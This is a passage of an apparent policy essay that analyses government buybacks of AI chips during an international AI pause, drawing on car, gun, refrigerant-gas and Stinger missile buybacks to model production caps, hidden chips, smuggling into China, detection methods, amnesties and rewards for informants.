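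The three studies agree fairly well on the sales gain during the scheme's two months, and all find that much or all of it later disappeared. Defenders could reply that the scheme was meant to move sales forward. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that earlier purchases were useful in the middle of a recession. But Copeland and Kahn (2011), in *The Production Impact of “Cash-for-Clunkers”*, found only a modest and brief effect on car production, because dealers met much of the demand from cars they already had.

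The effect of a chip buyback depends on how much computing power it removes and for how long. Buying a chip that its owner was about to scrap achieves almost nothing. If chips last five years, an average chip has about four years left, so a price of $17,200 per H100-equivalent comes to $4,300 for each year of computing removed. An A100 from 2022 or 2023 has perhaps a year and a half left, so the same price per H100-equivalent comes to about $11,500 a year (own arithmetic). A programme that pays only by capacity would therefore overpay for the oldest chips, which owners are also most willing to sell.

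### New chips for old

The scheme replaced every car it scrapped with a new one. This suited the government because the new cars were more fuel-efficient. According to NHTSA's *Consumer Assistance to Recycle and Save Act of 2009* (2009), the old vehicles averaged 15.8 miles per gallon and the new ones 24.9. A chip buyback, however, would defeat its own purpose if owners replaced their old chips with better ones. Swapping one A100 for one GB300, for example, would multiply the owner's computing power by nearly eight.

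No one has proposed a chip scheme that requires sellers to buy new chips, but they could still spend the money that way. Suppose a university sells eight A100s at the capacity price, for about $44,000. That is enough to buy a GB300 with almost the same computing power as all eight (own arithmetic). The new chip would use less electricity and have a full working life ahead of it, so the government would have paid to modernise the university's hardware.

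The same problem arises for the world as a whole. If governments bought and destroyed half of the 50 million H100-equivalents, new production would begin to refill the stock at once. The time until it was back at its original size is

time = ln(1 + g × B / s) / g

B is the number of H100-equivalents bought, and s is current sales, about 45 million a year. Sales are growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the growth rate, g, is ln 2.5, or 0.92. For B = 25 million, the answer is 0.45 years, or a little over five months.

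A halved stock would take less time to double than the almost nine months implied by its growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, because factories don't make fewer chips when fewer are in use. The table shows the recovery time for purchases of different sizes and for three paths of production.

| Share of stock bought | Cost at replacement price | Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | Sales stay at the late-2026 rate | Sales fall by 90% |
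|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $43 billion | 20 days | 20 days | 7 months |
| 25% | $215 billion | 3 months | 3.3 months | 2.8 years |
| 50% | $430 billion | 5.4 months | 6.7 months | 5.6 years |
| 100% | $860 billion | 9 months | 13 months | 11 years |

*Own arithmetic, for a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents. The times ignore chips that wear out.*

Growth in sales hardly matters for the smaller purchases. Epoch AI suggests that growth may be slowing, though its data cannot yet establish this. Even without further growth, if a government bought half the stock, factories could replace it in seven months.

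A year after the purchase, the world would still have fewer chips than without it, about 100 million H100-equivalents instead of 125 million. But the $430 billion would have delayed reaching 100 million by only three months (own arithmetic). To keep the stock at 25 million, governments would have to keep buying everything the factories made. This would cost about $1.3 trillion in the first year, more than buying the entire present stock.

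### Higher prices for the chips that remain

Buying chips also makes the remaining ones more valuable. The car scheme was too small to show this effect clearly. It scrapped fewer than 0.3 percent of the roughly 250 million vehicles on American roads (own arithmetic), and the Center for American Progress disputed claims that it had pushed up used-car prices. Buying half the world's AI chips would have a much clearer effect on the price of the rest.

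The effect depends on how strongly customers react to price. If a 1 percent rise in rents reduces demand for computing power by 1 percent, halving the supply doubles the rent from $2 to $4 an hour, and the owners who refused to sell would collect as much rent as all owners together did before. If customers react twice as strongly, the rent rises by 41 percent to $2.83, and a chip that earned $11,000 a year after costs would earn about $16,800 (own arithmetic). A ban on training would reduce demand and offset part of the increase in rent.

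Present conditions make a large rise plausible. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for running AI models seems to be growing much faster than capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one data centre with 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of another.

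Chip makers would gain too. Their factories are already at full capacity, so they could not quickly make more chips, but they could raise prices. A 20 percent price increase on 45 million H100-equivalents a year would bring them an extra $155 billion (own arithmetic), giving them both the money and a reason to build more factories. Owners who had just sold their chips would have $430 billion to spend and would be among the most eager buyers.

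If a small country bought chips alone, the price would hardly move, but imports would replace the chips it bought. The economists Cowen and Tabarrok explain why in a textbook example in which residents of Washington, DC buy 1,000 cheap used guns at $84 each. Because such guns are plentiful elsewhere in the country, dealers bring in more when the police start buying, and the price stays at $84. The police get their guns, and the residents still buy 1,000. A country with 1 percent of the world's chips would be in much the same position as Washington, but the United States, with more than 70 percent, would not.

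### How repeated buybacks can increase ownership

A buyback can also increase purchases before it happens, if people see it coming. Mullin (2001), in *Will gun buyback programs increase the quantity of guns?*, analysed guns as durable goods, whose cost to the owner depends partly on their resale value:

cost of owning = purchase price − expected value when sold

An unexpected buyback removes some of the guns people already own without changing the cost of owning a gun. But if the police return every year, anyone considering a new gun knows the police will buy it back later. This makes owning a gun cheaper, so more people buy one. The number of guns rises if these new purchases exceed the number the police collect.

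The same reasoning applies to chips. Suppose a company buys an H100-equivalent for $17,200, expects to use it for three years, and expects it to be worth $6,900 at the end. Owning it costs about $3,400 a year, excluding interest and electricity. If the company sees an even chance that a government will then buy the chip at its original price, the expected resale value rises to about $12,000 and the annual cost falls to $1,700 (own arithmetic). The extra orders encouraged by this lower cost would mostly raise prices while factories are at full capacity, but over several years they would pay for new factories.

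American cities have run many gun buybacks, but *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* reports no detectable fall in gun crime, and its data rule out a fall of more than 1.1 percent in the year after a buyback. Mullin's prediction concerns the number of guns, so this finding does not confirm it. A simpler explanation is that the programmes were small and collected low-quality guns. Tabarrok, in an article that the Show-Me Institute discusses, compares them to a sneaker buyback, in which people would hand in old pairs from their closets.

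A buyback that pays more than the market price can also attract people who buy goods only to resell them. In 1974 a federal agency declined to fund a city's gun buyback at $50 a gun, arguing that people would buy guns for less and sell them to the police.

### The factories that made more gas to destroy

A programme to destroy the greenhouse gas HFC-23 shows what can happen when the payment far exceeds the cost of making the unwanted product. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, factories in developing countries earned carbon credits for destroying the gas and could sell them to companies and governments in richer countries.

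According to Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?*, destroying the gas cost about 22 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent and could earn $16, some 70 times as much. Just 19 projects accounted for half of all the mechanism's credits.

The officials who designed the rules tried to stop companies from building new factories just to earn credits. Carbon Market Watch's *Clash of the Conventions* (2010) explains that a factory needed at least three years of operating history between 2000 and 2004 to qualify. The officials also limited the amount of refrigerant, and the amount of waste gas per tonne of refrigerant, that could earn credits. The rules did stop companies from building factories for the credits, but existing factories could still produce right up to the limits.

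Some factories appear to have produced more of the waste gas HFC-23 to earn credits for destroying it. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, pointed to two factories that increased their waste rates once credits became available. EIA (2010) also describes several others whose annual refrigerant output matched the amount eligible for credit. The World Bank, which had invested in these credits, defended the method. The rules also left some real reductions without credit, which may have roughly offset the excess credits across all the projects, but the safeguards clearly failed to remove the incentive to produce more waste gas.

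Carbon Market Watch notes that while the carbon credits rewarded HCFC-22 production, a fund under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was preparing to pay countries to reduce it. A government that bought chips while still subsidising chip factories would make a similar mistake.

The profit on a new chip is large, though much smaller than 70 to 1. Nvidia's margin is about three quarters, so an H100-equivalent that sells for $17,200 costs around $4,300 to make (own arithmetic). If a government offered even half the market price for new chips, Nvidia could profit by making chips for the government to destroy.

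Compensation to chip makers would be the closest parallel to HFC-23. Krueger's proposal includes payments to the companies that would have to close. If officials based those payments on forecast sales, makers would have reason to exaggerate their forecasts and expand their factories before a pause. Basing them on output in a year that ended before anyone expected compensation would avoid this. Schneider proposed giving credits for only part of the HFC-23 destroyed, which would reduce the reward for making more. The Dutch environmental agency PBL also considered paying for destruction through an international fund instead of the carbon market. A fund could pay just the 22 cents that destruction cost, which would remove almost all of the incentive to make more gas.

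### A cap on production

The only remedy that deals directly with new supply is to limit it. In the long run, the number of chips in use is

stock = annual output × working life

Even if sales stayed at the present 45 million H100-equivalents a year, the stock would settle at 225 million, assuming chips last five years. To hold it at 25 million, governments would have to limit output to 5 million a year, a reduction of almost 90 percent (own arithmetic). The limit would have to apply to computing power and memory rather than the number of chips, because makers could meet a limit on numbers by producing fewer, more powerful chips.

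Such a cap would eventually shrink the stock without any purchase, as old chips wore out. If all production stopped now, half of today's stock would reach the end of a five-year life by about spring 2031 (own arithmetic). Buying half the stock would therefore achieve that reduction a little over four years sooner. Without a cap, new chips would replace the purchased ones in about five months. Spending $430 billion on a buyback would therefore achieve far more after a cap than before one, and a government that can't secure a cap should probably not make a large purchase.

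A cap that cut sales by 90 percent would cost the makers about $700 billion a year in revenue at current prices, and roughly $500 billion in gross profit if they all had Nvidia's margin (own arithmetic). American law might not require compensation, but the makers would certainly ask for it. They would recover some of the loss because scarce chips would sell for more. Governments could collect part of the price increase by auctioning production rights under the cap, and use the money for the buyback.

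The cap would also need to cover every country with advanced chip factories. If the Taiwanese factories stopped and the Chinese ones did not, China could profit from high prices by expanding. China's output is a small part of the total today, so its expansion would weaken a cap gradually rather than defeat it at once.

### Cutoff dates, single rounds and bans on repurchase

A cutoff date excludes chips that their owners bought too recently. The car scheme's one-year rule had this effect and was easy to enforce through registration and insurance papers. Invoices and serial numbers could serve the same purpose for chips. The cutoff date should be earlier than the announcement, or the announcement will set off a rush to buy.

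The AI chip stock is so young that a cutoff at the end of 2025 would exclude 30 million of today's 50 million H100-equivalents. If sales kept growing for another year, it would exclude about 84 percent of the stock (own arithmetic). A strict date therefore protects the budget but leaves most computing power out of the programme. It also does not stop sellers from spending the proceeds on new chips.

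Holding a single round answers Mullin's objection if people believe there won't be another. Cash-for-clunkers gives them reason to doubt it, since Congress tripled the popular scheme's budget within two weeks. A chip programme that fell short of its target would create similar pressure for a second round, and no Congress can bind the next one. Announcing in advance that any later offer will be lower may be more credible. If a typical chip loses $3,440 of book value in a year, an offer that falls by $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, gives owners a reason to sell early and makes buying chips for a later round unlikely to be profitable.

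Governments could also forbid sellers to buy replacements. Australia did roughly this in its gun buyback of 1996 and 1997 by banning the types of gun it was buying, so owners could not lawfully replace them with the same kind. As an island nation, it also had no neighbouring state with looser laws. In surveys, the share of households with a gun fell from 15 percent in 1992 to 8 percent in 2000, though other causes may explain some of the fall. Reuter and Mouzos (2003) judged the effects on violent crime and suicide to be modest, but found that the share of murders committed with firearms dropped sharply.

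Banning only sellers from buying new chips would not reduce the total number of chips. While demand exceeds supply, other customers will take any chips that sellers are barred from buying. Sellers could also rent capacity from a cloud company, which would then order more chips. To reduce the total, the ban would have to apply to all buyers, which amounts to a production cap.

A ban on sellers buying replacements would be more useful in a programme limited to small clusters, where the aim is to move computing power out of places that inspectors can't easily see. A cloud company could buy the chips that a university had given up without undermining that aim, as long as they went into a monitored facility. Paying sellers partly in computing time would make the ban easier to accept. The cash-for-clunkers credit could only be spent on a new car, and a chip credit could likewise be limited to monitored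 computing.

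## Why owners would hide chips and what would change their minds

A production cap would stop new chips from replacing the ones a government buys, but owners could still hide chips they already have. Whether they do depends on what a hidden chip is worth, how likely officials are to find it, and what the penalty would be.

### The price that makes selling worthwhile

Suppose a hidden chip is worth V to its owner and officials will find it with probability q. An owner who is caught loses the chip and pays a fine, F. On average, hiding the chip is then worth (1 − q)V − qF, so selling is better when

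price > (1 − q)V − qF

For example, suppose a chip is worth $60,000 to its owner (V) and the fine for hiding it is $50,000 (F). If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the expected value of keeping the chip is $54,000 and the expected fine is $5,000, so the owner will sell only for more than $49,000. If the chance is 50 percent, the owner will sell for anything above $5,000. Above about 55 percent, the owner would do better to give the chip away than to hide it (own arithmetic).

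Raising the chance of discovery lowers the required price much more than raising the fine does. Each extra 10 percentage points lowers the price by $11,000, whereas adding $10,000 to the fine lowers it by only $1,000 when the chance of discovery is 10 percent. At that chance, the fine would have to be $540,000 per chip to make hiding worthless. Many owners could never pay that, and a larger fine does little more to deter a company that a smaller one would already bankrupt.

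The required chance of finding a hidden chip also depends heavily on V, the chip's value to its owner. When the government offers the replacement price of $17,200, it needs a 39 percent chance if the chip is worth $60,000. It needs only a 6 or 7 percent chance if the chip is worth $21,800, the earlier estimate of its future earnings (own arithmetic).

The formula assumes that owners care only about money. Most universities and companies would probably obey the law even if hiding chips paid slightly better, because they have auditors, lenders and reputations to consider. The formula matters for the minority who would consider breaking the law. Their decision depends on how likely they think discovery is over the whole time they expect to keep the chip hidden. A 10 percent chance of discovery each year comes to about 41 percent over five years (own arithmetic).

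### How a pause changes the value of a hidden chip

A pause could push V well above today's market price. Anyone who still wanted to train a forbidden model could no longer rent the computing power openly, and a production cap would make chips scarcer. If research continued, better algorithms would also let the same chip do more each year.

American export controls on China have already had this effect on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price. One dealer got more than $100 million for about 2,000 H100-equivalents that had cost roughly $50 million. A broker arranged a $120 million order for 2,400, or $50,000 each (own arithmetic). It is therefore quite possible that at least some buyers would value a chip at $60,000 during a worldwide pause.

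For most owners, though, the value of a hidden chip (V) would probably fall. A cloud company can't advertise hidden chips to customers, and a university can't easily publish research done on them. Both could rent legal computing from a monitored facility for ordinary work. A single purchase price would therefore attract owners who have little use for a hidden chip, but not those who want one for forbidden training, whom the pause is meant to stop.

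Owners may also wait if they expect a better offer. Suppose the government pays $20,000 now and an owner expects it to pay $30,000 next year. If the chance of discovery before then is 10 percent and the fine is $50,000, waiting is worth $22,000 on average, so the owner waits. If the chance is 20 percent, waiting is worth only $14,000 and the owner sells at once (own arithmetic, ignoring what the chip earns during the year). If the government raises its price whenever sales are disappointing, the remaining owners will learn to hold out for more, unless officials are finding a good share of the hidden chips.

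### When a government hides the chips

A government with a secret AI project is unlikely to give it up for cash. Its V is the military or political advantage it hopes to gain, which may be worth far more than the market price of the hardware. There is also no court above it that can simply fine it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on penalties much heavier than a fine. Its executive council could call for sanctions or demand that the state give up hardware. As a last resort, other states could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities. But a powerful government may doubt that its rivals would dare to use these penalties.

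Such a government can also influence q in ways a private owner cannot. It controls its own airspace, may have power over the electricity companies whose records would help inspectors, and can imprison people who talk.

A government also has reason to hide chips if it expects its rival to keep a secret reserve, even if it would prefer that neither did. A buyback would not remove this motive, but good inspections of the rival might. Scher and colleagues propose that parties could demand inspections of suspicious sites in another state up to 20 times a year, and that the United States and China each run an independent verification effort.

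### The missiles the CIA tried to buy back

In the 1980s the CIA supplied Afghan fighters with about 2,300 Stingers, shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, for their war against the Soviet Union. After Soviet forces left, American officials worried that terrorists would use the remaining missiles against airliners, so the CIA tried to buy them back. The Stingers had passed through Pakistan's intelligence service to many Afghan commanders, so the CIA had no reliable list of who held them. It also had no practical way to punish anyone who kept one. With q and F both near zero, the CIA had to pay each holder the full value of the missile.

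An initial $10 million brought in few Stinger missiles, and in 1993 the CIA asked Congress for $55 million more. In *Ghost Wars* (2004), a history of the CIA in Afghanistan, the journalist Steve Coll puts the usual price at $80,000 to $150,000 per missile, far more than a Stinger cost new. At those prices, $65 million would buy 430 to 810 missiles (own arithmetic). Coll reports that about 600 were still missing in 1996. Afghan fighters had fired many of the others during the war, so the CIA did not buy all of them back.

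Some holders would not sell even at these prices. According to Coll, the Taliban had 53 Stingers in 1997, worth $5 million to $8 million at the going rate, and turned down an American offer because they expected to need the missiles against Iran. A group that wants chips for a forbidden training run might well refuse too.

### Gun buybacks without a full register

Australia and New Zealand had police and courts to back up their gun buybacks, but neither had a complete register of the guns it was buying.

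Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, along with pump-action shotguns, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. Over the following year, owners handed in more than 640,000 guns, about a fifth of all the guns in the country. They received about A$304 million at published prices, or roughly A$475 per gun (own arithmetic). Nobody knew how many of the banned guns remained in private hands, partly because New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania had not required owners to register rifles and shotguns.

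In 2016 the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission estimated that the country had more than 260,000 illegal guns, which allows a rough estimate of compliance. If owners had held back all of these guns in 1996 and 1997, they would have handed in about 71 percent of their banned guns (own arithmetic). The true share could be higher, because many illegal guns have other origins. It could also be lower, because people who hide guns do not answer surveys about them and the 260,000 figure is uncertain.

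After a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in March 2019, New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns and paid owners 95, 70 or 25 percent of a listed price, depending on the gun's condition. By the end of the buyback in December, police had collected about 56,000 guns and paid about NZ$102 million for guns and parts. Estimates of how many banned guns people owned ranged from 55,000 to 240,000, so owners could have handed in anywhere from 23 percent to nearly all of them (own arithmetic).

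New Zealand had stopped registering most individual guns in 1983 and kept only a list of licensed owners. Police could write to those owners but could not ask a particular person what had happened to a particular rifle. An owner who said nothing therefore ran little risk unless a search for some other reason turned up the gun. The country opened a new register in 2023, more than three years after the buyback ended. Australia required all its states to register guns as part of the same reform as its buyback, which made a hidden gun harder to sell or use openly afterwards.

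### Finding clusters of different sizes

Governments would have better records of AI chips than New Zealand had of guns, and large clusters, unlike small ones, are much easier to see than guns. The table shows how Scher and colleagues rate methods for finding and gathering clusters within a country, and gives the deadline for registering clusters of each size.

| Method | 100,000 chips | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
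|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | day 1 | day 1 | day 10 | day 100 | year 2 |
| Compulsory reporting | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Sales and supply records | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat | somewhat |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat |
| Interviews and human intelligence | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat |
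| Satellites and aircraft | very useful | very useful | somewhat | no role | no role |
| Electricity monitoring | somewhat | somewhat | no role | no role | no role |
| Black-market monitoring | no role | no role | somewhat | very useful | very useful |
| Sting operations | no role | no role | no role | very useful | very useful |
| Tracking through chip software | no role | no role | no role | somewhat | somewhat |
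| Whistleblowers | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |

*Sizes are in H100-equivalents. No method has a role for a single chip, which the draft agreement does not cover.*

On the first day, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from taking chips out. By the tenth day, they would have gone through the records of server makers and interviewed people who build and maintain data centres. Foreign inspectors would meanwhile visit sites with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters, in case one had become a data centre. Between day 10 and day 100, owners would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents to secure sites, and inspectors would accompany all major transfers. The search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents would take the rest of the two years.

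Scher and colleagues rate the methods differently when one country is checking another. In that case, they consider whistleblowers and sales records very useful at every size, but they see no role for sting operations, because running one across a border raises questions of sovereignty.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains why physical detection gets much harder below 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment, which is unusual on a fairly small building. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A cluster of 100 draws about as much power as a medium-sized commercial customer, of which there are millions, and has no distinctive external features.

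Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence for this limit includes a test of a program that classifies satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a small test of one program, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they warn that governments could not entirely rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

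Inspectors could not visit every candidate site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. With 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, foreign inspectors would need good tips about where to go.

Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), prefer to track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding buildings. They point out that the computing power chips deliver per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, so the same amount of computing power fits into a less conspicuous site each year. A pause that stopped production would stop this trend for hidden stocks, since their owners could not get newer chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly argues that whistleblowers and records of each chip's movements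 could work even if a secret project spread its computing over fairly small clusters.

### What public maps leave out

Epoch AI has tried to map the world's AI data centres using satellite images, building permits and company statements. As of 3 December 2026, its *Methodology* puts the map's coverage at 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity (90 percent confidence interval 30 to 79 percent). The other 54 percent would be about 27 million H100-equivalents, based on the earlier estimate of the stock (own arithmetic).

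Owners are probably not hiding most of this missing capacity. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mainly in the United States, and has not tried to find everything else. It also says that some sites are too obscure to appear in the news or existing databases, that many local governments don't put permits online, and that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

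Coverage has also grown quickly. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* puts it at 15 percent in November 2025. By September 2026 it was 44 percent across 86 sites, and the map now includes 96. A small nonprofit that cannot demand records nearly tripled its coverage in about a year, so governments with that power could presumably find far more.

Sales records already cover more chips than the map does. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners as a group and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this too, leaving about a million with no known owner. An inspector who knows the owner can ask where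 the chips are, even if the records don't show which building they are in.

### Chips smuggled into China

Smuggled chips are the largest known gap in the sales records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, but they give no source for this range. Epoch AI has since made a more detailed estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about 3 percent of the world's stock at the time and roughly a third of China's.

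Epoch AI combined two methods. It added up cases from indictments and press investigations, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undiscovered cases. This gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in the Chinese market by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000. Both methods use some of the same reporting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

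Two of the reported cases account for most of the chips. In one, American prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that passed much of it on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's checks of its data centres found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Epoch AI puts the two cases together at up to 250,000 H100-equivalents. Both cases are still allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

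Other reporting suggests the problem is larger than the known cases. The research group C4ADS (2026) describes Megaspeed's ownership as complex, with possible ties to China. The group thinks its findings almost certainly understate how many chips smugglers divert, because it used only six months of government records. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia.

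Epoch AI also roughly estimates q in its model, assuming that investigators and journalists have uncovered about a quarter of the smuggled computing power, though the share could be from 10 to 80 percent. The estimate is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is more of an informed guess than a measurement. With V at $60,000 and F at $50,000, a q of 25 percent gives a required price of $32,500 (own arithmetic).

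The real price would probably be higher, because hidden chips are often discovered too late to be recovered. For a smuggler who risks the fine but never loses the chip, hiding is worth V − qF, or $47,500 in this example (own arithmetic). Inspections can also fail. William's order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly.

Epoch AI notes that selling smuggled chips is legal within China, so during a pause a Chinese company holding them might not object to registering them with its own government. It would be much more reluctant to let American inspectors read the serial numbers, because that could expose its suppliers to prosecution and cut off its future deliveries.

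### Whether governments could find 98.5 percent

Plan A assumes that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* explains that most chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

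The first part of this argument is strong, since five American companies own most of the stock and very large sites are difficult to conceal. The second part depends on honest record-keeping, and the manufacturer's customer records are most likely to be wrong for smuggled chips. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's stock, the United States would have to find more than 95 percent of them to account for 98.5 percent of all chips in China, even if it had already found every chip that China acquired legally (own arithmetic).

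The estimate is plausible if both governments want to find every chip, since each could search its own territory with police powers and help from its electricity companies. It is less plausible if one of them wants to hide some. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that as many as a million H100-equivalents could be unaccounted for, which is about 5 percent of the stock they examined and more than three times what Plan A allows. Their figure is a rough upper bound based on public information, and intelligence agencies might do much better.

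The missing 1.5 percent would come to 750,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, or 75,000 in China if China has a tenth of the stock. In working data centres, 75,000 could take under four hours to reach the training level that the MIRI draft forbids (own arithmetic). Superintelligence would need far more computation, though, and Plan A calculates that a country that hid 1.5 percent of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it. That period could be considerably shorter if the true share were 5 percent, or if the hidden team improved its algorithms faster than expected.

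Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if officials can track every new chip from the factory, they need to look for hidden chips only among those made before the agreement began. The number of hidden chips would also fall as chips failed.

### The American export rule of November 2026

A new US Commerce Department rule will produce better records of chips abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files certain reports.

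The rule also covers chips that never enter China. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount as a "total processing performance" of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s (own arithmetic). Data centres that work together as a single system count as one.

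To comply, data centres and suppliers have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. A government planning a buyback could use the resulting records to find clusters near the 1,000 mark, where satellite detection becomes unreliable. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue.

The rule does not produce a list of chips that smugglers have already diverted. It may also raise V for those chips, because Chinese companies will find it harder to rent computing power abroad and may pay more for hardware at home. A stricter control therefore both improves detection and makes smuggling more profitable, and it is not clear which effect will be larger.

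### Sales records and amnesties

The table starts from the earlier example and shows how different measures would change the lowest price an owner would accept. The assumed changes are illustrative.

| Measure | Assumed change | Lowest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|
| No further measures | V = $60,000, F = $50,000, q = 10% | $49,000 |
| Prosecuting people who sell smuggled chips to the programme | selling brings an expected penalty of $20,000 | $69,000 |
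| Larger fines | F rises to $150,000 | $39,000 |
| Rewards for informants | q rises to 30% | $27,000 |
| Legal computing time for people who sell | V falls to $25,000 | $17,500 |
| Good sales records | q rises to 50% | $5,000 |

*Own arithmetic. Each row changes only one thing.*

Sales records would be most useful for tracking chips that are still with their first buyer. If Nvidia's records show that a company bought 500 H100s and the company can show inspectors only 450, it has to explain the other 50. For such chips the chance of discovery could be close to 100 percent, and the government would not need to offer more than the ordinary price. Records help much less once a chip has changed hands. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that Plan A would require future buyers to register and to get permission before reselling, and compares this to the American rules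 for addictive medicines such as Xanax. To cover much of the stock, such a rule would have to start well before a pause.

An amnesty removes the penalty for coming forward. In the table's second row, an owner of smuggled chips who fears prosecution demands $69,000, which is $20,000 more than an owner who doesn't. A promise not to prosecute would therefore save the government $20,000 per chip and cost it almost nothing. But the promise would have to bind every country whose laws the seller might have broken. A broker in Singapore would gain little from an amnesty there if American prosecutors could still charge him.

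Amnesties can work without payment. In 2017, two decades after its buyback, Australia held a three-month amnesty in which people handed in about 57,000 guns for no compensation. But if amnesties were frequent, owners would lose little by waiting for the next one, as with frequent buybacks. A chip amnesty should have a firm closing date, with heavier penalties afterwards.

### Rewards for informants

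A hidden cluster needs people to run it, and each of them could report it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then about 5 percent a year if five people know and 39 percent if 50 do (own arithmetic). Rewards would therefore work best against large clusters and organisations with many staff, and least well against a single researcher hiding 16 chips.

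The reward could come out of the fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases. On the same terms, someone who reported 1,000 hidden chips, fined at $50,000 each, could receive $5 million to $15 million (own arithmetic). That might persuade a technician to take a considerable risk. Owners would also have to pay staff more to keep the secret, which lowers V. Officials would need to ask for evidence before paying, or they would spend much of their time on false tips.

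Informants inside a state project face much greater danger, so Scher and colleagues' draft includes protection from retaliation and asylum abroad. They mention two American precedents: a 1949 law that let in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists. They also consider paying whistleblowers, but warn that other governments may see this as paying their citizens to defect.

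Scher and colleagues expect that governments would sign such an agreement only when many people were worried about AI, and that some of those working on a secret project would therefore probably want to report it. This argument is reasonable for a company or a university, but less convincing for a military programme, which could choose people who thought the project was necessary and watch them closely. Scher and colleagues reply that even such a programme would need many people.

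### Paying more for undeclared chips

David Krueger's proposal to pay a large mark-up for unaccounted-for chips has a serious weakness, because it gives owners a strong reason not to declare their chips. If the government paid $17,200 for a declared chip and $49,000 for an undeclared one, a company that passed off 1,000 registered chips as undeclared would gain an extra $31.8 million (own arithmetic).

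Officials could limit this by checking serial numbers. If the records show that the seller or a connected company bought the chip from the manufacturer, the government would pay the ordinary price. It would pay the premium only for chips that investigators could not have traced to their holder. This would keep the cost fairly low. If 1.5 percent of the world's stock were hidden, buying it all at $49,000 per H100-equivalent would cost $37 billion, compared with $13 billion at the ordinary price. Buying the world's entire stock at the ordinary price would cost $860 billion (own arithmetic for all three totals).

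However, smugglers would be among the main beneficiaries, and the prospect of a premium would encourage more smuggling before the programme began. A cutoff date would limit this, as in other buybacks, and the manufacturer's records would show when each chip was made.

Owners wait when they expect a better offer, so officials should offer the highest price when the amnesty begins and lower the price every month. After the amnesty ended, the government would pay only informants. It would not have to buy the chips it found, provided the new law allowed it to confiscate undeclared ones.

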